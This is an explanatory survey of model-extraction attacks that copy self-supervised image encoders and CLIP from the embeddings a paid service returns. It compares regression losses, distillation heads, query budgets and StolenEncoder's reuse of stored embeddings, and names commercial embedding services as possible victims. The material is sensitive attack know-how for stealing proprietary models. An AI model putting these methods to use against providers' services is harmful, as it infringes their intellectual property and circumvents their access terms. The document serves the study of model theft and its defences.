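# Copying self-supervised image encoders and CLIP from their embeddings

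## Image encoders, embedding services and what counts as a copy

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. Images with similar content get similar embeddings, so programs can search, group or classify images from their embeddings alone. Several companies keep encoders on their own servers and sell access to them. A customer uploads an image and receives its embedding. Anyone who collects enough of these pairs can train a second encoder to produce nearly the same embeddings for the same images. Security researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. The encoder behind the service is the victim encoder, and the copy is the surrogate encoder. A query is one image sent to the victim and the embedding it returns.

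Researchers copied classifiers, which return a label or a short list of scores, well before they copied encoders. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used part of a public collection of 1.3 million images to copy a classifier trained on a billion private ones. The first two papers on image encoders, *StolenEncoder* by Liu, Jia and colleagues and *Can't Steal?* by Sha, He and colleagues, whose method is called Cont-Steal, came out in January 2022. In May of that year, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues compared a range of training losses for the surrogate in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* and argued that known defences for classifiers do not carry over to encoders.

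### Embeddings and downstream classifiers

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the total by the length of each vector. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings contain many more numbers. A ResNet-50, a common vision network, returns 2,048 per image.

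Most experiments on copying judge an encoder by its performance on a downstream task, usually classification. Suppose a shop wants to sort photographs of clothes into ten categories and has a few thousand labelled examples. It runs each example through the encoder once and stores the embedding. It then trains a small classifier to predict the category from the embedding. The encoder stays frozen, meaning that this training changes none of its weights. To sort a new photograph, the shop computes its embedding and passes it to the classifier.

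When the small classifier is a single linear layer, researchers call it a linear probe. With 2,048 inputs and ten categories, it has 20,480 weights and ten offsets, and it can only compute weighted sums of its inputs and add the offsets. Its accuracy therefore depends heavily on how well the encoder has already separated the categories, which makes it a convenient test of the encoder. Dziedzic and colleagues and Sha and colleagues use a linear layer. Liu and colleagues use a somewhat stronger classifier with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with those in the other papers.

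### How engineers train encoders

Most encoders in this literature use self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the images themselves rather than from hand-made labels.

Contrastive training compares views, which are randomly altered versions of images, for example cropped, flipped or recoloured. SimCLR, a method that Google researchers published in 2020, makes two views of each image in a batch, so 256 images yield 512 views. For any one view, the other view of the same image is its positive partner and the remaining 510 are negatives. A small extra network, the projection head, maps the encoder's embeddings into the space where the views are compared. The loss is based on how well the model picks out a view's partner from the 511 other views. Each of the 511 gets a score, computed by dividing its cosine similarity to the given view by a constant called the temperature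 and then taking the exponential. The partner's score divided by the sum of all 511 scores is the probability assigned to the partner, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss falls as the embeddings of an image's two views move closer together and further from those of other images. A low temperature gives the most similar negatives more weight. After training, engineers discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

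MoCo draws its negatives from a queue of embeddings that a slowly changing copy of the encoder produced for earlier batches. BYOL and SimSiam use no negatives. They pass the embedding of one view through a small prediction network and train the output to match the embedding of the other view. Without negatives, the encoder could meet this objective by giving every image the same embedding. SimSiam avoids this collapse by applying the prediction network to only one of the two branches and blocking the training signal through the other.

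Masked-image encoders learn by predicting hidden parts of an image. The best known is the masked autoencoder, or MAE, which Kaiming He and colleagues at Facebook introduced in 2021. Training divides each image into square patches, hides about three quarters of them at random, and gives the encoder only the rest. A smaller network, the decoder, predicts the pixels of the hidden patches from the encoder's output. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixels, and the decoder is discarded after training. This loss does not compare different views of the same image. The views may still have similar embeddings, but a copier cannot rely on that as it can when the victim encoder was trained with a contrastive loss.

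OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. The loss is again contrastive, with captions in place of second views. Within a batch, it falls when each image lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions, and each caption lies closer to its own image than to the other images. Because the two encoders share one embedding space, a user can classify a picture without further training by embedding the phrases "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and choosing the one nearer to the picture. On 30 November 2026 the French company Mistral released a model nicknamed Clipstral, with 1.2 billion parameters and downloadable weights, that puts images, video and text in one such space. A copier who sends only pictures to a CLIP service copies only the image encoder, and the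 surrogate will work with the original text encoder only if its embeddings lie in nearly the same places as the victim's.

### Embeddings for sale

Training a large encoder from scratch is expensive, which gives its owner a reason to keep it private. According to Liu and colleagues, training CLIP took 432 hours on 592 V100 graphics processors. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, December 2026) reports that Google, Amazon, ByteDance and others offer their leading multimodal embedding models, which take images as well as text, only through an interface on the provider's servers, while Alibaba, Tencent, NVIDIA and others let anyone download the weights. Companies in both groups withhold the full data, recipes and code for the later stages of training.

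Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2* describes a model, generally available since 22 April 2026, that turns an image into 3,072 numbers unless the customer chooses fewer. Cohere's Embed 5 Pro accepts up to 96 images per request and returns between 256 and 2,048 numbers for each. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made its own service generally available in October 2025, according to *Announcing Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* (2025). Customers can choose an embedding length of 256, 384, 1,024 or 3,072 numbers, and AWS's *Using Nova Embeddings* lists classification among the supported uses, along with search and clustering.

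These services can return different embeddings for the same picture. Amazon lets the customer state a purpose, such as retrieval or classification, and tunes the embedding to it. Google offers task instructions to similar effect, and Cohere can also return a compressed version that stores each number in eight bits or only one. A copier would have to choose one combination of settings before the first query, and would copy the encoder under those settings. Most of the victim encoders in the 2022 papers were simpler networks with a single output. The researchers had trained these themselves or downloaded them, so they could check the surrogate against the original at no cost. Liu and colleagues also copied one paid service, Clarifai's General Embedding encoder.

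### What the copier can see and know

A threat model states what an attacker knows and can do. Here the copier has the access of an ordinary customer, who can send any image and read the embedding that comes back. The copier cannot see the weights, the inner layers or the gradients (how the output would change with each weight). The copier also has a surrogate dataset, a collection of images that need no labels, and can send only a limited number of queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats this query budget as a standard constraint on all kinds of model copying, since providers charge for queries and cap their rate.

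The other assumptions vary. Liu and colleagues consider three kinds of surrogate dataset: part of the victim's own training data, new images from the same source, and images from a different source. A copier who knows the victim's architecture can reuse it, and one who doesn't can choose a high-capacity network. Their standard experiment uses the harder case for both data and architecture. They train the victim, a ResNet-18, on one of three modest image collections, and the surrogate, a larger ResNet-34, on ImageNet pictures. Dziedzic and colleagues also vary whether the copier knows the victim's loss function and the augmentations used to create its training views. Some of their attacks need that knowledge, including one that first tries to rebuild the victim's discarded projection head. Their simplest attack, which directly compares the two encoders' embeddings, does not need it and did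 as well or better in most of their tests.

Commercial embedding services in 2026 publish little about how their encoders were trained, so it is realistic to make pessimistic assumptions about what a copier knows. Experiments that give the copier the victim's training images are better read as an upper bound on how well copying works.

### Useful, faithful or identical

"Copy" can mean several things. Jagielski and colleagues worked out the distinctions for classifiers, and they transfer to encoders with small changes.

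The least demanding aim is a surrogate encoder that supports classifiers about as accurate as those built on the victim, even if they misclassify different images. This is enough for a customer who wants to stop paying for queries or a rival who wants to sell embeddings too.

A more demanding aim is an encoder that behaves like the victim, mistakes included. Jagielski and colleagues call this fidelity, and they note that it conflicts with accuracy whenever the victim is imperfect, because a faithful copy has to reproduce the victim's errors. Fidelity matters to someone who wants to use the surrogate to prepare other attacks, for example to design subtly altered images that will also fool systems built on the victim. Sha and colleagues make a similar distinction between "theft" and "utility", where "utility", somewhat confusingly, refers to the more faithful copy.

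Fidelity for an encoder, unlike a classifier, includes whether its embeddings can be used interchangeably with the victim's. Cohere sells a fast version of Embed 5 whose embeddings share a space with those of the Pro version, so a customer can index a collection with one and search it with the other. A surrogate that reproduced its victim's embeddings exactly would be interchangeable with it in the same way. If the surrogate's embeddings were instead a rotated version of the victim's, a new linear probe trained on them would perform as well as one trained on the victim's, because its weights can absorb the rotation, but the surrogate would be useless for searching an index built with the victim's embeddings.

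A copier who has only inputs and outputs cannot recover a network's exact weights, because different weights can produce the same outputs. Take one neuron in a network with ReLU activations, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the neuron's incoming weights and its offset, and halving its outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged for every image, so no query can distinguish the new network from the original. Swapping two neurons along with their connections has the same effect. At best a copier could find some network that gives identical outputs on all possible inputs, but Jagielski and colleagues prove that in the worst case even this takes impractically many queries. Some two-layer networks, 3k neurons wide, take on the order of 256 to the power k queries to copy perfectly when the inputs are 8-bit pixels, which is already about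 17 million at a width of nine neurons. They also extracted a two-layer network directly, given outputs at very high numerical precision, but modern encoders are far deeper than that. Work on copying encoders aims for usefulness and similar behaviour rather than exact weights.

The common measure of a surrogate's usefulness is the accuracy ratio, which is downstream accuracy with the surrogate divided by downstream accuracy with the victim. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues copied an encoder they had trained on STL10, a collection of everyday photographs, and then built a classifier for German traffic signs on each encoder. The victim's classifier was right on 74.97% of the test images and the surrogate's on 74.57%, an accuracy ratio of 99%. The ratio can exceed 100% if the surrogate suits the task better than the victim.

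Agreement measures how closely the surrogate matches the victim's behaviour. It is the share of test images on which the classifiers built on victim and surrogate give the same answer, right or wrong. Suppose each classifier gets eight out of ten images right, but their mistakes fall on different images. The accuracy ratio is 100%, but the classifiers disagree on four images, so agreement is 60%.

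Sha and colleagues tested a suspicion they shared with Dziedzic and colleagues, that an embedding reveals more about a model than a classifier's label does. They trained a victim encoder with SimCLR on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and copied it once from its embeddings and once from the labels predicted by a classifier on top of it. When the copier also used CIFAR10 pictures, the copy made from embeddings agreed with the victim on 78.5% of the CIFAR10 test images, and the copy made from labels agreed on 71.2%. When the copier had only photographs of house numbers, the figures were 50.7% and 19.2%. Some of that second gap probably comes from the set-up. The copied encoder gets a new linear layer trained on labelled pictures from the real task, whereas the copied classifier has to learn what a frog or a truck looks like from the labels the victim assigns to house numbers.

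## Regression: training the surrogate to output the victim's embeddings

The most direct way to copy an encoder is to train the surrogate to output the same embeddings. This is regression, because the embeddings are numerical targets. Sha and colleagues call it the conventional attack, because earlier attacks on classifiers trained the surrogate to match the victim's labels in the same way. *Refine, Discriminate and Align* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses it as a baseline.

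### The procedure

The copier first sends each of N unlabelled images to the victim once and stores the embedding that comes back, so training needs no further queries. For 2,500 images and a victim that returns 512 numbers per image, the stored embeddings total 1.28 million numbers, or about five megabytes at 32 bits each.

The surrogate usually begins with random weights and learns from small batches, 64 images at a time in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. For each batch, the training program computes the surrogate's embeddings, measures how far they lie from the stored ones, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the average distance. A typical run makes a hundred passes, or epochs, through the images. With 2,500 small images, Wu and colleagues needed less than four minutes of training. The quantity to minimise is

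L = (1/N) · Σᵢ d(V(xᵢ), S(xᵢ))

where xᵢ is the i-th image, V(xᵢ) the stored victim embedding, S(xᵢ) the surrogate's current embedding, and d a distance between two vectors. Liu and colleagues use Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. Sha and colleagues use squared error, which leaves out the square root.

Dziedzic and colleagues show that training with squared error corrects each entry of the surrogate's embedding in proportion to that entry's error. If the victim returned (3, 4) and the surrogate returns (4, 3), the errors are +1 and −1, so the update pushes the first entry down and the second up equally strongly. A real embedding has hundreds of entries, so each image provides hundreds of these corrections.

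Regression works fairly well against a small victim. Dziedzic and colleagues sent 9,000 pictures from the CIFAR10 test set to an encoder trained with SimCLR on the CIFAR10 training set. Linear probes on the surrogate trained with squared error reached 75.5% accuracy on CIFAR10, 64.8% on STL10 and 58.8% on SVHN, a set of house numbers, compared with 79.0%, 67.9% and 65.1% for probes on the victim.

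The larger victim, trained on ImageNet and returning 2,048 numbers, was much harder to copy this way. Even with 200,000 ImageNet pictures as queries, the squared-error surrogate reached only 56.1% on CIFAR10, against the victim's 90.3%. On STL10 its accuracy was 49.5% with 50,000 queries, 27.1% with 100,000 and 47.8% with 200,000. Doubling the queries should not nearly halve the accuracy, so part of the failure probably comes from the training rather than from what the embeddings reveal.

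### When the output sizes differ

The distance can be computed only if both vectors have the same number of entries. The standard experiment of Liu and colleagues needs no adjustment because ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 both output 512 entries. Copying a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18 does need one, because the ResNet-50 outputs 2,048.

The same problem arises in distillation, where engineers train a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher", usually one they own or can download. *SimReg* (Navaneet, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to multiply the student's embedding by a matrix of learned weights and add learned offsets to get a vector of the teacher's size. Going from 512 to 2,048 numbers takes about a million weights, which are trained together with the student. *Geometric Foundation Model Distillation for Efficient Lunar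 3D Reconstruction* (2026) uses the same kind of learned projection when distilling a model that builds 3D scenes from images.

The added part, called a head, can also be a small network of several layers. Navaneet and colleagues trained a compact student, MobileNet-v2, with different heads and kept each head in place for the test. Probe accuracy on ImageNet was 58.3% with a single linear layer and 68.5% with four layers, and the deeper head also brought the student's outputs closer to the teacher's. In a ResNet-18 student, the final output of the head matched the teacher much better than the head's middle layers did, but probes trained on that output were slightly less accurate (65.2%) than probes trained on the embedding from before the head (65.7%).

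A copier can therefore discard the head if they only want good downstream classifiers, but they need it to search an index built from the victim's embeddings, because only the head's output lies in the victim's embedding space.

Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell (2024), in *Preserving Angles Improves Feature Distillation of Foundation Models*, object to mapping the student up to the teacher's size because the head can absorb part of what the student should learn, and nothing forces it to preserve the cosine similarities between images. Their method, CosPress, instead learns to compress the teacher's embeddings to the student's size and trains the student on the compressed versions. Any linear map from 2,048 numbers to 512 sends some different vectors to the same point, so the compression cannot be perfect for all possible inputs. For a finite set of points, however, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss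 lemma guarantees a map with limited distortion, where the limit depends on the number of points and the number of remaining dimensions. CosPress trains its map to change the pattern of similarities among the images in a batch as little as possible.

The benefit was clearest when Mannix and colleagues tested whether a model can tell pictures of the ImageNet categories from other pictures, using a score on which guessing gets 50 and perfect separation gets 100. On the pictures least like ImageNet, a teacher from DINOv2, a public family of self-supervised encoders, scored 92.7. A student with an upward map scored 74.2, and the CosPress student scored 91.0. The student with the upward map was trained on squared error and the CosPress student on cosine distance, so the direction of the map may not explain the whole gap. Both students also learned from the teacher's embeddings of individual image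 patches, which a service that returns one vector per picture does not provide.

### Embeddings against labels

Dziedzic and colleagues suspect that embeddings reveal more than labels because they are much larger. A label that names one of ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10). An embedding of 512 32-bit numbers takes up 16,384 bits, and one of 2,048 such numbers takes up 65,536.

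Much of the information in an embedding is redundant, however. Liu and colleagues tested rounding as a possible defence. When they rounded every number in their CIFAR10 encoder's embeddings to one decimal place, the surrogate's accuracy on German traffic signs fell only from 79.4% to 77.1%. When they kept the 50 largest of the 512 entries and set the rest to zero, accuracy was still 74.5%.

A better reason to expect embeddings to have an advantage over labels is that they are informative even about pictures that fit none of the classifier's categories. If the classifier labels a picture of a house number "frog", the label reveals little about how the network represents digits, but the embedding can still reflect the picture's strokes and colours.

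The results of Sha and colleagues fit this account, since embeddings had a much larger advantage over labels when the queries were house numbers than when they were CIFAR10 pictures. Embeddings also worked better than the classifier's full list of scores. With STL10 photographs as queries, the copy trained on embeddings classified 50.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 35.9% for the copy trained on scores.

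In those tests, only the copied encoder got a new linear layer trained on real labels. In their own experiment, Dziedzic and colleagues removed this difference by replacing the last layer of a classifier copied from labels with a new one trained on the real task. On CIFAR10 this raised the classifier's accuracy only from 65.6% to 66.9%, while the copy made from embeddings reached 75.5%. The copy made from labels reached 56.0% on STL10 and 38.1% on SVHN, compared with 64.6% and 69.6% for the copy made from embeddings.

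Those embedding figures do not measure regression, because they are identical to the ones Dziedzic and colleagues report elsewhere for a contrastive loss. Regression did about as well on CIFAR10 and STL10. On SVHN it reached 58.8%, so about a third of the 31-point advantage there came from the choice of loss. Embeddings still have a wide advantage on SVHN with regression.

The explanation is less certain than the result, because neither group varied the number of values returned while holding everything else fixed. An embedding also comes from an earlier point in the network than a label, before the classifier discards information it doesn't need to tell its ten categories apart. That alone could account for much of the difference.

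### Direction and length

The choice of distance d determines which errors training penalises most. Suppose the victim's embedding of a picture is (3, 4). One surrogate returns (6, 8), which points in the same direction but is twice as long. Its cosine similarity to the victim's embedding is 1, and its Euclidean distance from it is 5. Another surrogate returns (4, 3), which has the right length but points in a slightly different direction. Its cosine similarity is 0.96, and its Euclidean distance is about 1.41. The first surrogate therefore has the lower loss under cosine distance (1 minus the similarity), and the second has the lower loss under Euclidean distance.

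The two measures are closely related. For a victim vector v and a surrogate vector s at an angle θ to each other,

‖v − s‖² = (‖v‖ − ‖s‖)² + 2‖v‖‖s‖(1 − cos θ)

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The first term penalises a wrong length and the second a wrong direction. For (6, 8) the terms are 25 and 0, and for (4, 3) they are 0 and 2. Because the second term contains both lengths, squared error takes errors of direction more seriously for images with long embeddings.

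If the copier first scales both embeddings to length 1, the squared error becomes 2(1 − cos θ), which is twice the cosine distance. Navaneet and colleagues scale them this way, so their regression ignores the embeddings' original lengths.

Whether length matters depends on what the surrogate is for. If the surrogate's embeddings are all twice as long as the victim's, a classifier trained on them can compensate by halving its weights. Compensating is harder if the lengths are wrong by a different factor for each image. Length has no effect on a search that ranks pictures by cosine similarity, but it does matter for numerical agreement with the victim. *LM-SPT*, a 2025 paper on speech models, shows that the best student under cosine loss can never be closer to its teacher in squared error than the best student under squared error.

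### Which distance works better

Liu and colleagues tried both distances, along with the sum of absolute differences, on encoders trained on three image collections. In every case Euclidean distance gave the most accurate traffic-sign classifier and cosine distance the least accurate, with a gap of 15 to 19 percentage points. Wu and colleagues found the reverse when they compared squared error with cosine similarity on seven downstream tasks. Cosine similarity gave higher accuracy on all seven, with an average of 72.54% against 61.00%.

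The experiments overlap on one victim and one task, which makes a direct comparison possible.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | ResNet-18, SimCLR on CIFAR10 | ResNet-18, SimCLR on CIFAR10 |
| Surrogate | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 |
| Images | 2,500 from ImageNet | 2,500 from Tiny ImageNet |
| Target for each image | embedding of the unaltered image | average embedding of ten views |
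| Downstream classifier | two hidden layers, 500 epochs | one linear layer, 100 epochs |
| Traffic signs, victim | 80.67% | 61.76% |
| Traffic signs, Euclidean or squared error | 79.43% | 32.79% |
| Traffic signs, cosine | 61.07% | 55.53% |

Liu and colleagues attribute their result to cosine distance ignoring length, so the surrogate's embeddings may differ substantially from the victim's even when the directions match. That is true, but each downstream classifier trains on the surrogate's own embeddings and can partly adapt to them. If ignoring length explained the result, cosine distance should also have done badly for Wu and colleagues.

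Smaller training steps may better explain why cosine distance did poorly in the first experiment. When the victim's vector is (3, 4) and the surrogate's is (4, 3), the slope of the Euclidean distance with respect to the surrogate's output is 1. The slope of the cosine distance is 0.056, about 18 times smaller, and it shrinks further as the embeddings grow in magnitude. Liu and colleagues' published algorithm is plain gradient descent, in which a smaller slope means a smaller step, and they kept all other settings fixed when they changed the distance. Their surrogate was sensitive to undertraining. With Euclidean distance, a learning rate ten times lower cut its accuracy from 79.4% to 72.2%, and stopping after 10 epochs instead of 100 cut it to 51.1%. Wu and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each weight's updates according to the size of recent slopes, so a loss with small slopes would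 have been at little disadvantage.

The averaged targets are a likely cause of squared error's collapse in the second experiment. Averaging vectors that point in different directions shortens them. For example, the mean of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), whose length is only 0.71. The length of an averaged target therefore depends partly on how much the embeddings of the ten views differ in direction, and squared error trains the surrogate to match that length, while cosine does not.

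Averaging cannot be the full explanation, though. Wu and colleagues also reran Liu and colleagues' method, which uses a single stored embedding per image, on the same victim. On traffic signs it reached 63.7% of the victim's accuracy, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 98%. If the rerun kept the original Euclidean distance, something else in the second set-up reduced the accuracy of surrogates trained with losses that include length.

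The conflicting results may come from the different downstream classifiers. A linear layer can separate categories only with flat boundaries, while a classifier with two hidden layers can use curved ones, so a surrogate that gets the embeddings roughly right but blurs the categories would lose more accuracy under a linear probe. The smaller surrogate network may also have had difficulty fitting direction and length together. A third difference is that Wu and colleagues tested the surrogate after every epoch and kept the version with the best nearest-neighbour accuracy on CIFAR10. If that test ranks neighbours by cosine similarity, as such tests often do, it favours surrogates with correct directions. Neither group tried both distances with both kinds of classifier, or tuned the learning rate separately for each distance, so the cause of the conflict is unknown.

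### Evidence from distillation

Distillation work mostly uses cosine distance, or at least rescales the embeddings before comparing them. Navaneet and colleagues report results for a ResNet-18 student and a ResNet-50 teacher trained with MoCo. The teacher's probe accuracy on ImageNet is 70.8%. The student reached 52.2% with regression on the raw embeddings, and 58.2% with batch normalisation, which shifts and scales every entry to a common range. Their own version, which uses vectors of length 1 and a four-layer head, reached 65.1%, though part of that gain comes from the head.

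*Leveraging Foundation Models via Knowledge Distillation in Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) also reports better results from cosine loss than from squared error when transferring DINOv2's embeddings to a program that tracks objects in video. In *Learning Task-Agnostic Representations through Multi-Teacher Distillation* (2025), students trained with squared error reached their minimum loss after about 40 epochs but did worse on downstream tasks than students trained with a more flexible loss. The more flexible loss includes a learned estimate of the error to expect in each part of the embedding, and squared error is the special case in which that estimate is the same everywhere.

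Several recent systems combine the two distances. *Theia* (2024), which distils several vision models into one for robots, uses a weighted average of cosine distance and smooth L1, a loss that behaves like squared error for small differences and absolute error for large ones. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) uses cosine distance alone for the vector that summarises the whole image, but for the patch vectors it combines cosine distance, weighted 0.9, with smooth L1, weighted 0.1. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, however, adding a squared-error term to cosine similarity raised the average over the seven tasks only from 72.54% to 72.55%.

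Both *Theia* and *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* also normalise the teacher's outputs before computing any loss. *Theia* does this entry by entry, using the mean and variance over the ImageNet training pictures. Without this step, entries with a large spread dominate the squared error. If one entry typically varies by 10 and another by 0.1, the same relative mistake adds 10,000 times as much to the error in the first. A copier can compute the means and variances from the stored embeddings, train on the normalised values, and reverse the scaling afterwards to return to the victim's space. The copier can also reuse the stored embeddings for any number of training runs with different distances and learning rates, and compare the results on a labelled public dataset, without querying the victim again.

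## Reusing one stored embedding for many views

Plain regression trains the surrogate on the same few thousand pictures in every epoch, and a large network can learn to reproduce the victim's embeddings of those pictures without doing well on new ones. Engineers usually counter this overfitting by training on random views, so the network rarely gets exactly the same input twice. But the stored embeddings belong to the unaltered pictures, and getting the victim's embedding of each new view would require another query. StolenEncoder, the method of Liu and colleagues, still trains on these views, using each original picture's stored embedding as the target for all its views.

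### The objective and the algorithm

The method keeps the regression loss, here called L₁. Let A(xᵢ) be a random view of picture xᵢ. The obvious way to add views is a second term that compares the two encoders on the same view:

L₂′ = (1/N) · Σᵢ d(V(A(xᵢ)), S(A(xᵢ)))

Each V(A(xᵢ)) takes a query. StolenEncoder puts the stored embedding in its place:

L₂ = (1/N) · Σᵢ d(V(xᵢ), S(A(xᵢ)))

The surrogate then minimises L₁ + λL₂, where Liu and colleagues set the weight λ to 20 by default. At that setting, the views carry 20/21 of the total weight, or about 95%. Setting λ to zero gives plain regression. Accuracy on traffic signs rose as λ increased from zero, then levelled off at large values.

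The algorithm is plain regression with altered views of the pictures added. For each batch, the training program makes one new random view of every picture, runs both through the surrogate, and measures how far each output is from the picture's stored embedding. It adds 20 times the average error on the views to the average error on the originals, and adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce this sum. Over a standard run of 100 epochs, each stored embedding serves as the target for 100 views of its picture.

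By default the program flips pictures horizontally, shifts their colours and turns some of them grey. It does not crop them, although the victims' training included random crops.

### Counting the queries

Suppose the surrogate dataset has N pictures and training lasts e epochs. L₁ takes N queries in total, since the copier stores the replies. L₂′ takes another N in every epoch because the views change each time, so the total is (e + 1)N. With L₂, the total stays at N. For 1,500 pictures and 100 epochs, the total is 151,500 queries with L₂′ and 1,500 with L₂.

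Over e epochs, reusing stored embeddings cuts the number of queries by a factor of e + 1 whatever the size of the dataset, so the saving grows with longer training. When Liu and colleagues doubled the run from 100 to 200 epochs with 2,500 pictures, the surrogate's accuracy on traffic signs rose from 79.4% to 81.7% with no extra queries. With fresh views, the additional epochs would have required 250,000 more queries.

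As a compromise, a copier could also make a fixed set of k views of each picture and query the original and each view once, which takes (k + 1)N queries for N pictures. With ten views of each of 1,500 pictures, that is 16,500 queries. Some later methods use roughly this approach, though they average the returned embeddings into a single target.

### Regression, local pretraining, fresh queries and reuse

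Liu and colleagues tested the substitution on their CIFAR10 victim, with ImageNet pictures as queries and traffic signs as the downstream task. The victim's classifier scores 80.67% on that task. They compared StolenEncoder with plain regression, a version that queries the victim for every view, and an encoder that never uses the victim. They trained this last encoder by running SimCLR on the copier's own pictures, with the same settings as for the victim.

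| Training method | 1,500 pictures: queries | 1,500 pictures: accuracy | 2,500 pictures: queries | 2,500 pictures: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression without views | 1,500 | 44.47% | 2,500 | 51.50% |
| Local pretraining | 0 | 66.42% | 0 | 71.40% |
| Views with fresh queries | 151,500 | 76.71% | 252,500 | 79.11% |
| Views with reused embeddings | 1,500 | 77.73% | 2,500 | 79.17% |

Reusing one stored embedding for many views worked as well as querying each view separately, with about 1% as many queries. It also beat regression by 33 points with the smaller image set and by 28 with the larger.

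Local pretraining shows how accurate a surrogate could be without querying the victim. With 1,500 pictures, plain regression scored 22 points below local pretraining, so a copier would have done better to pretrain locally than to use regression. StolenEncoder beat local pretraining by 11.3 points with 1,500 pictures and by 7.8 with 2,500. The advantage shrinks because local pretraining gains more from the extra pictures, while StolenEncoder is already close to the victim's accuracy.

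Liu and colleagues then tried all 16 combinations of cropping, flipping, colour shifts and greyscale, using 2,500 pictures. The 15 combinations with at least one alteration scored between 71.5% and 79.9%, compared with 51.5% for no alterations. Cropping alone scored 74.8%, greyscale 76.2%, flipping 76.9% and colour shifts 78.5%. They conclude that a copier does not need to know which alterations the victim's owner used in training.

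These results also raise a doubt about the comparison with plain regression. The usual recipe for contrastive training turns only one view in five grey; *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson and Gouk, 2021) gives it in full for MoCo. If Liu and colleagues kept that proportion, four in five views in their greyscale-only run were identical to the original picture. Yet that run was 25 points more accurate than the one without views, a gain that seems unlikely to come from altering a fifth of the pictures.

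Another possible explanation is the weight λ. When most views are unaltered, L₁ + 20L₂ is close to 21L₁, and its gradient is about 21 times as large. With plain gradient descent and the same learning rate, the steps are larger too, so the regression baseline may have been undertrained. Its 51.5% is close to the 51.1% that the full method reached when stopped after 10 epochs instead of 100. The ablation does not include regression with a higher learning rate, which would have tested this explanation. The explanation fails if the actual code used Adam, which rescales its steps.

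Some independent evidence suggests that views help. Wu and colleagues, whose standard set-up uses Adam, reran both methods with 2,500 pictures against a CIFAR10 victim of the same kind. StolenEncoder had a higher accuracy ratio than plain regression on all seven downstream tasks, averaging 82% against 64%. The gain ranged from 1.4 points on pictures of clothing to 43 on traffic signs. The two reruns may also have used different distances, so views may not account for all of the gain.

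The comparison between reuse and fresh queries escapes this problem, since both versions give the views the same weight.

### The invariance premise

Reusing a stored embedding is justified if the victim is nearly invariant to the views, meaning that it returns nearly the same embedding for every view of a picture. Contrastive training encourages this invariance on the victim's own training pictures, but it must also carry over to the copier's pictures, which are different. If it does, the stored embedding is close to what the victim would have returned for each view, and the copier can use it as the target.

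For Euclidean distance, the last step follows from the triangle inequality:

d(V(A(x)), S(A(x))) ≤ d(V(x), S(A(x))) + d(V(x), V(A(x)))

The left side is the surrogate's true error on a view. The first term on the right is the error that StolenEncoder minimises, and the second is the distance the victim's embedding moves when the picture changes. If the victim returns (3, 4) for a photograph and (3.3, 3.6) for its greyscale version, a surrogate that returns (3, 4) for the greyscale version has zero loss under reuse but a true error of 0.5. Reuse therefore adds little error when the victim's embeddings move only a little.

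Ericsson and Gouk measured this movement for a ResNet-50 they had trained with MoCo on ImageNet, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures outside the training set. They centred and rescaled the embeddings so that every direction had the same spread, then computed the cosine similarity between each picture's embedding and those of its altered versions. The similarity was 0.95 for horizontal flips, 0.96 for greyscale, 0.93 for changes of hue, 0.77 for changes of brightness and only 0.19 for crops. In an untrained network, it was 0.56 for flips and 0.81 for greyscale.

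The crops in this test were harsh, covering between a quarter and three quarters of the picture's height and width. The smallest kept about 6% of its area, whereas the training crops kept at least 20%. Still, the low figure suggests that the premise is much safer for flips and colour changes than for crops. The experiments with StolenEncoder also suggest this. Adding crops to a combination of other alterations lowered accuracy in five cases out of seven, and by about one point on average across all seven, though differences of that size between single runs may be chance. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.95, two vectors of equal length differ by about a third of their length.

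Invariance also depends on how the owner trained the encoder. Ericsson and Gouk trained a second encoder with only crops and flips, and its similarity for greyscale was 0.65, lower than in the untrained network. If a copier uses colour views against such a victim, the surrogate trains on targets that differ noticeably from the embeddings the victim would return for those views. OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder with crops as the only alteration. StolenEncoder's default views don't include crops, but Liu and colleagues still obtained a usable copy.

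The most direct objection is to the assumption about the copier's own pictures. Wu and colleagues argue that the embeddings of different versions of a picture are only modestly similar when the copier's pictures differ from the victim's training data. They made 500 altered crops of each of five pictures and plotted the embeddings from an encoder trained on CIFAR10. Some crops landed far from the rest of their group, and some landed among the crops of another picture. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the embedding of any single version a biased target.

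The plot is weak evidence against StolenEncoder in its default form because it uses crops, which the default views leave out. The plotting method, t-SNE, also reduces hundreds of dimensions to two and preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves distances between groups. In the supplement to *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, Wu and colleagues add a numerical comparison for one picture. The average embedding of 50 views was more similar to the individual views than the original picture's embedding was. The average has an advantage in this test because it is computed from those same 50 embeddings, so only the size of the gap is informative, and one picture cannot show how large the gap typically is.

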